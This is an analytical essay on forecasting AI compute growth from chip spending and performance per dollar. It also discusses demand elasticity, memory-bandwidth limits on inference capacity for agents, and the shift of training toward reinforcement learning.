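Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending on AI chips has grown about 68% a year. Other evidence is broadly consistent with this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 55% a year. A rising share of that money goes to chips. Dean estimated that AI servers would rise from 33% of Amazon's capital spending in 2024 to 48% in 2025, and from 42% to 58% of Google's.

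Spending had not begun to slow by August 2026. Chen (2026) reports in the trade publication DIGITIMES that Nvidia's year-on-year growth had accelerated for four quarters in a row. Its revenue from hyperscalers had doubled, and the other half of its data-centre business was growing even faster. Higher prices can account for part of a rise in revenue, so computing power may not have accelerated with it.

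The following table shows how much the computing power sold each year would grow in five years under different assumptions:

| Growth in spending per year | Performance per dollar up 39% a year | Up 49% a year | Up 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 69 | 98 | 430 |
| 30% | 19 | 27 | 119 |
| None | 5 | 7 | 32 |

If spending growth fell from 68% to 30%, compute sales after five years would be lower by a factor of 3.6. The choice between 39% and 49% changes them by a factor of 1.4. Even if performance per dollar doubled every year, it would not make up for a halt in spending growth.

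One forecaster has made a similar argument about training runs. The argument assumes that training compute now grows about 3.7 times a year and that spending will eventually hit a ceiling, leaving better hardware as the only source of growth. If performance per dollar rises 2.2-fold every two years, or about 48% a year, scaling slows by a factor of

ln 3.7 ÷ ln 1.48 = 3.3

and if it rises 40% a year, by a factor of 3.9. Both would be severe slowdowns, and the difference between the two hardware rates takes ten years to reach a factor of two. The forecaster thinks that larger packages and Nvidia's high margins could sustain the faster rate until slightly after 2030.

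The argument holds for the size of the slowdown, but the hardware rate matters more once the slowdown has begun. If spending keeps growing at its current rate, a tenfold increase in yearly sales takes 30 months on the faster path and 33 months on the slower one. If spending is flat, it takes 5.8 years on the faster path and 7.0 years on the slower one. A gap that shifts a forecast for 2030 by a few months could therefore shift a forecast for the late 2030s by more than a year.

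The hardware rate currently matters even less for the leading AI companies, because they are also taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If rental prices followed chip prices, Anthropic's computing power would grow 5.6-fold a year with the slower hardware trend and 6.0-fold with the faster one. OpenAI tripled the electrical power of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so performance per watt contributed a factor of only 1.3.

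Dean's forecast for the leading company works the same way. The company's computing power grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, because the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.25 and the company's share of it by 1.5. Dean gives the yearly improvement in performance per dollar as a factor of 1.4 in one place and 1.5 in another, so the company's spending has to grow by a factor of 2.4 or 2.3 a year. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the company's revenue.

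Frontier training runs show the same pattern over a longer period. Epoch AI finds that the computing they use has grown fivefold a year since 2020 while their cost has grown 3.5-fold, so performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.4 a year. But a company cannot raise its share of the world's chips forever. Once the shares settle, growth in its computing will fall towards the world's rate.

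### Does cheaper compute raise spending?

These calculations treat spending and performance per dollar as independent, which is a simplification. If computing gets cheaper, uses that were too expensive become worthwhile, and companies may spend more in total. Economists describe this response with a price elasticity, ε:

extra computing bought = (extra performance per dollar)^ε

When computing gets cheaper, companies keep their spending fixed if the elasticity ε is 1, so the earlier results still hold. They spend more if ε is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

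| Elasticity | Extra computing after five years, 49% against 39% | Time gained, at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 2 months |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 4.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.7 times | 7 months |
| 2 | 2.0 times | 9 months |

A strong response can double the value of the gap, but that value is still less than a year. The response would matter more if the speed-up were large. With yearly doubling and an elasticity of 2, the sixfold difference after five years would become 38-fold.

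There is some evidence that demand responds strongly to lower prices. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the number of tokens people want AI systems to process is growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI points out that more efficient models lower the cost of each token, which creates demand by making new uses affordable. But a token from a small model takes much less computing power than one from a large model, so the tenfold figure doesn't directly measure growth in demand for computing power. Better models would also have raised demand even if prices hadn't changed.

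The reply is weaker for two reasons. First, spending growth of 68% a year already includes buyers' response to falling costs, so a forecast should add only their response to the extra ten percentage points. Second, when chips, memory or power are scarce, extra money mostly raises prices. Rents several times the cost of ownership and Nvidia's planned price increases suggest that this is happening now. The response would have its full effect only after TSMC, memory makers and power-plant builders had expanded, which takes years.

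### Capacity for running agents

The forecasts discussed so far count only arithmetic. The Inference Performance Index, from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also counts memory and links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses the index and reports 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. The first figure is about 1.8 times the second, and growth of 49% a year instead of 39% would take about eight years to produce the same difference.

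Epoch AI's earlier model of inference, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, helps explain how the two can diverge. It considers a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, to a number of users, *B*, at once. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The arithmetic and the memory traffic can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the total time:

time = the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

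The first expression is the arithmetic. In the second, the 869 milliseconds are the time needed to read the weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form. The rack's memory can deliver that in about 0.87 milliseconds, but the rack has to read the weights again for each of the 1,000 output tokens. The 0.5*B* is mostly the time needed to read the data stored for each conversation.

With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 919. Doubling the rack's memory bandwidth would halve the total time, while doubling its arithmetic speed would not reduce it. With 2,000 users, the arithmetic takes 3,000 milliseconds and the memory traffic about 1,900, so faster arithmetic helps. The two times are equal at 869 users. Tests on real hardware reached only about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, so memory is the limit more often than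 in these theoretical calculations.

Agents place further demands on memory and networking. SemiAnalysis explains that they repeatedly use the same stored text, so a serving system has to send each request to the machine that already holds the relevant data or move the data quickly between machines. Long sessions also fill the chips' own memory, and the overflow goes to slower memory or disks. Faster links and larger memories therefore let a data centre run more agents even if its peak arithmetic speed does not change.

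In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4 times a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1 times. It argued that the slower of the two would determine long-run growth, and its model gave growth of about 3.4 times a year for both short and long requests. The November figure of 4.6 is higher than either trend. One likely reason is that the May model did not represent links between chips separately, so it missed the benefit of moving from servers with eight chips to racks with 72. The estimates of arithmetic growth also differ, at 3.4 in May and 2.6 in November, so the two studies probably cover different periods or sets of chips.

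If the November rates continued for three years, capacity would grow 18-fold at 2.6 times a year and 97-fold at 4.6 times a year. A forecast of deployed AI based on arithmetic alone could therefore be too low by a factor of five. But one year of data is a weak basis for extending these rates, and each company moves to large racks only once. Growth of about 3.4 times a year seems a safer central assumption for agents until the index covers several generations.

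Even that rate would fall far short of tenfold growth in demand. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of each request, and that demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year. The faster hardware trend would offset only about 7% of that growth a year, so it would barely delay a shortage.

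Dean's forecast already treats deployment separately from training. It estimates how many AI researchers a company could run in 2027 from memory bandwidth and capacity, without using H100e or peak arithmetic speed. The example is a hypothetical inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, running a model whose weights take up 5 terabytes. Another 11 terabytes hold the stored text of 440 copies working in parallel. Each step has to read all 16 terabytes, so each copy generates 720 ÷ 16, or 45, tokens a second, and a thousand such chips run 440,000 copies. Spreading each set of weights over ten chips, with only ten copies per set, would give 1,000 copies at about 1,350 tokens a second each.

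Forecasts of training runs can rely more on chips' arithmetic speed, because training processes many tokens at once and reuses each weight many times after reading it. That may become less true as companies shift to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from how well they score. Dean expected training after the initial stage, much of it reinforcement learning, to rise from 40% of a leading company's training compute in 2024 to 60% in 2026 and 95% by late 2027. As generating text becomes a larger part of training, growth in training will also depend more on memory and links.
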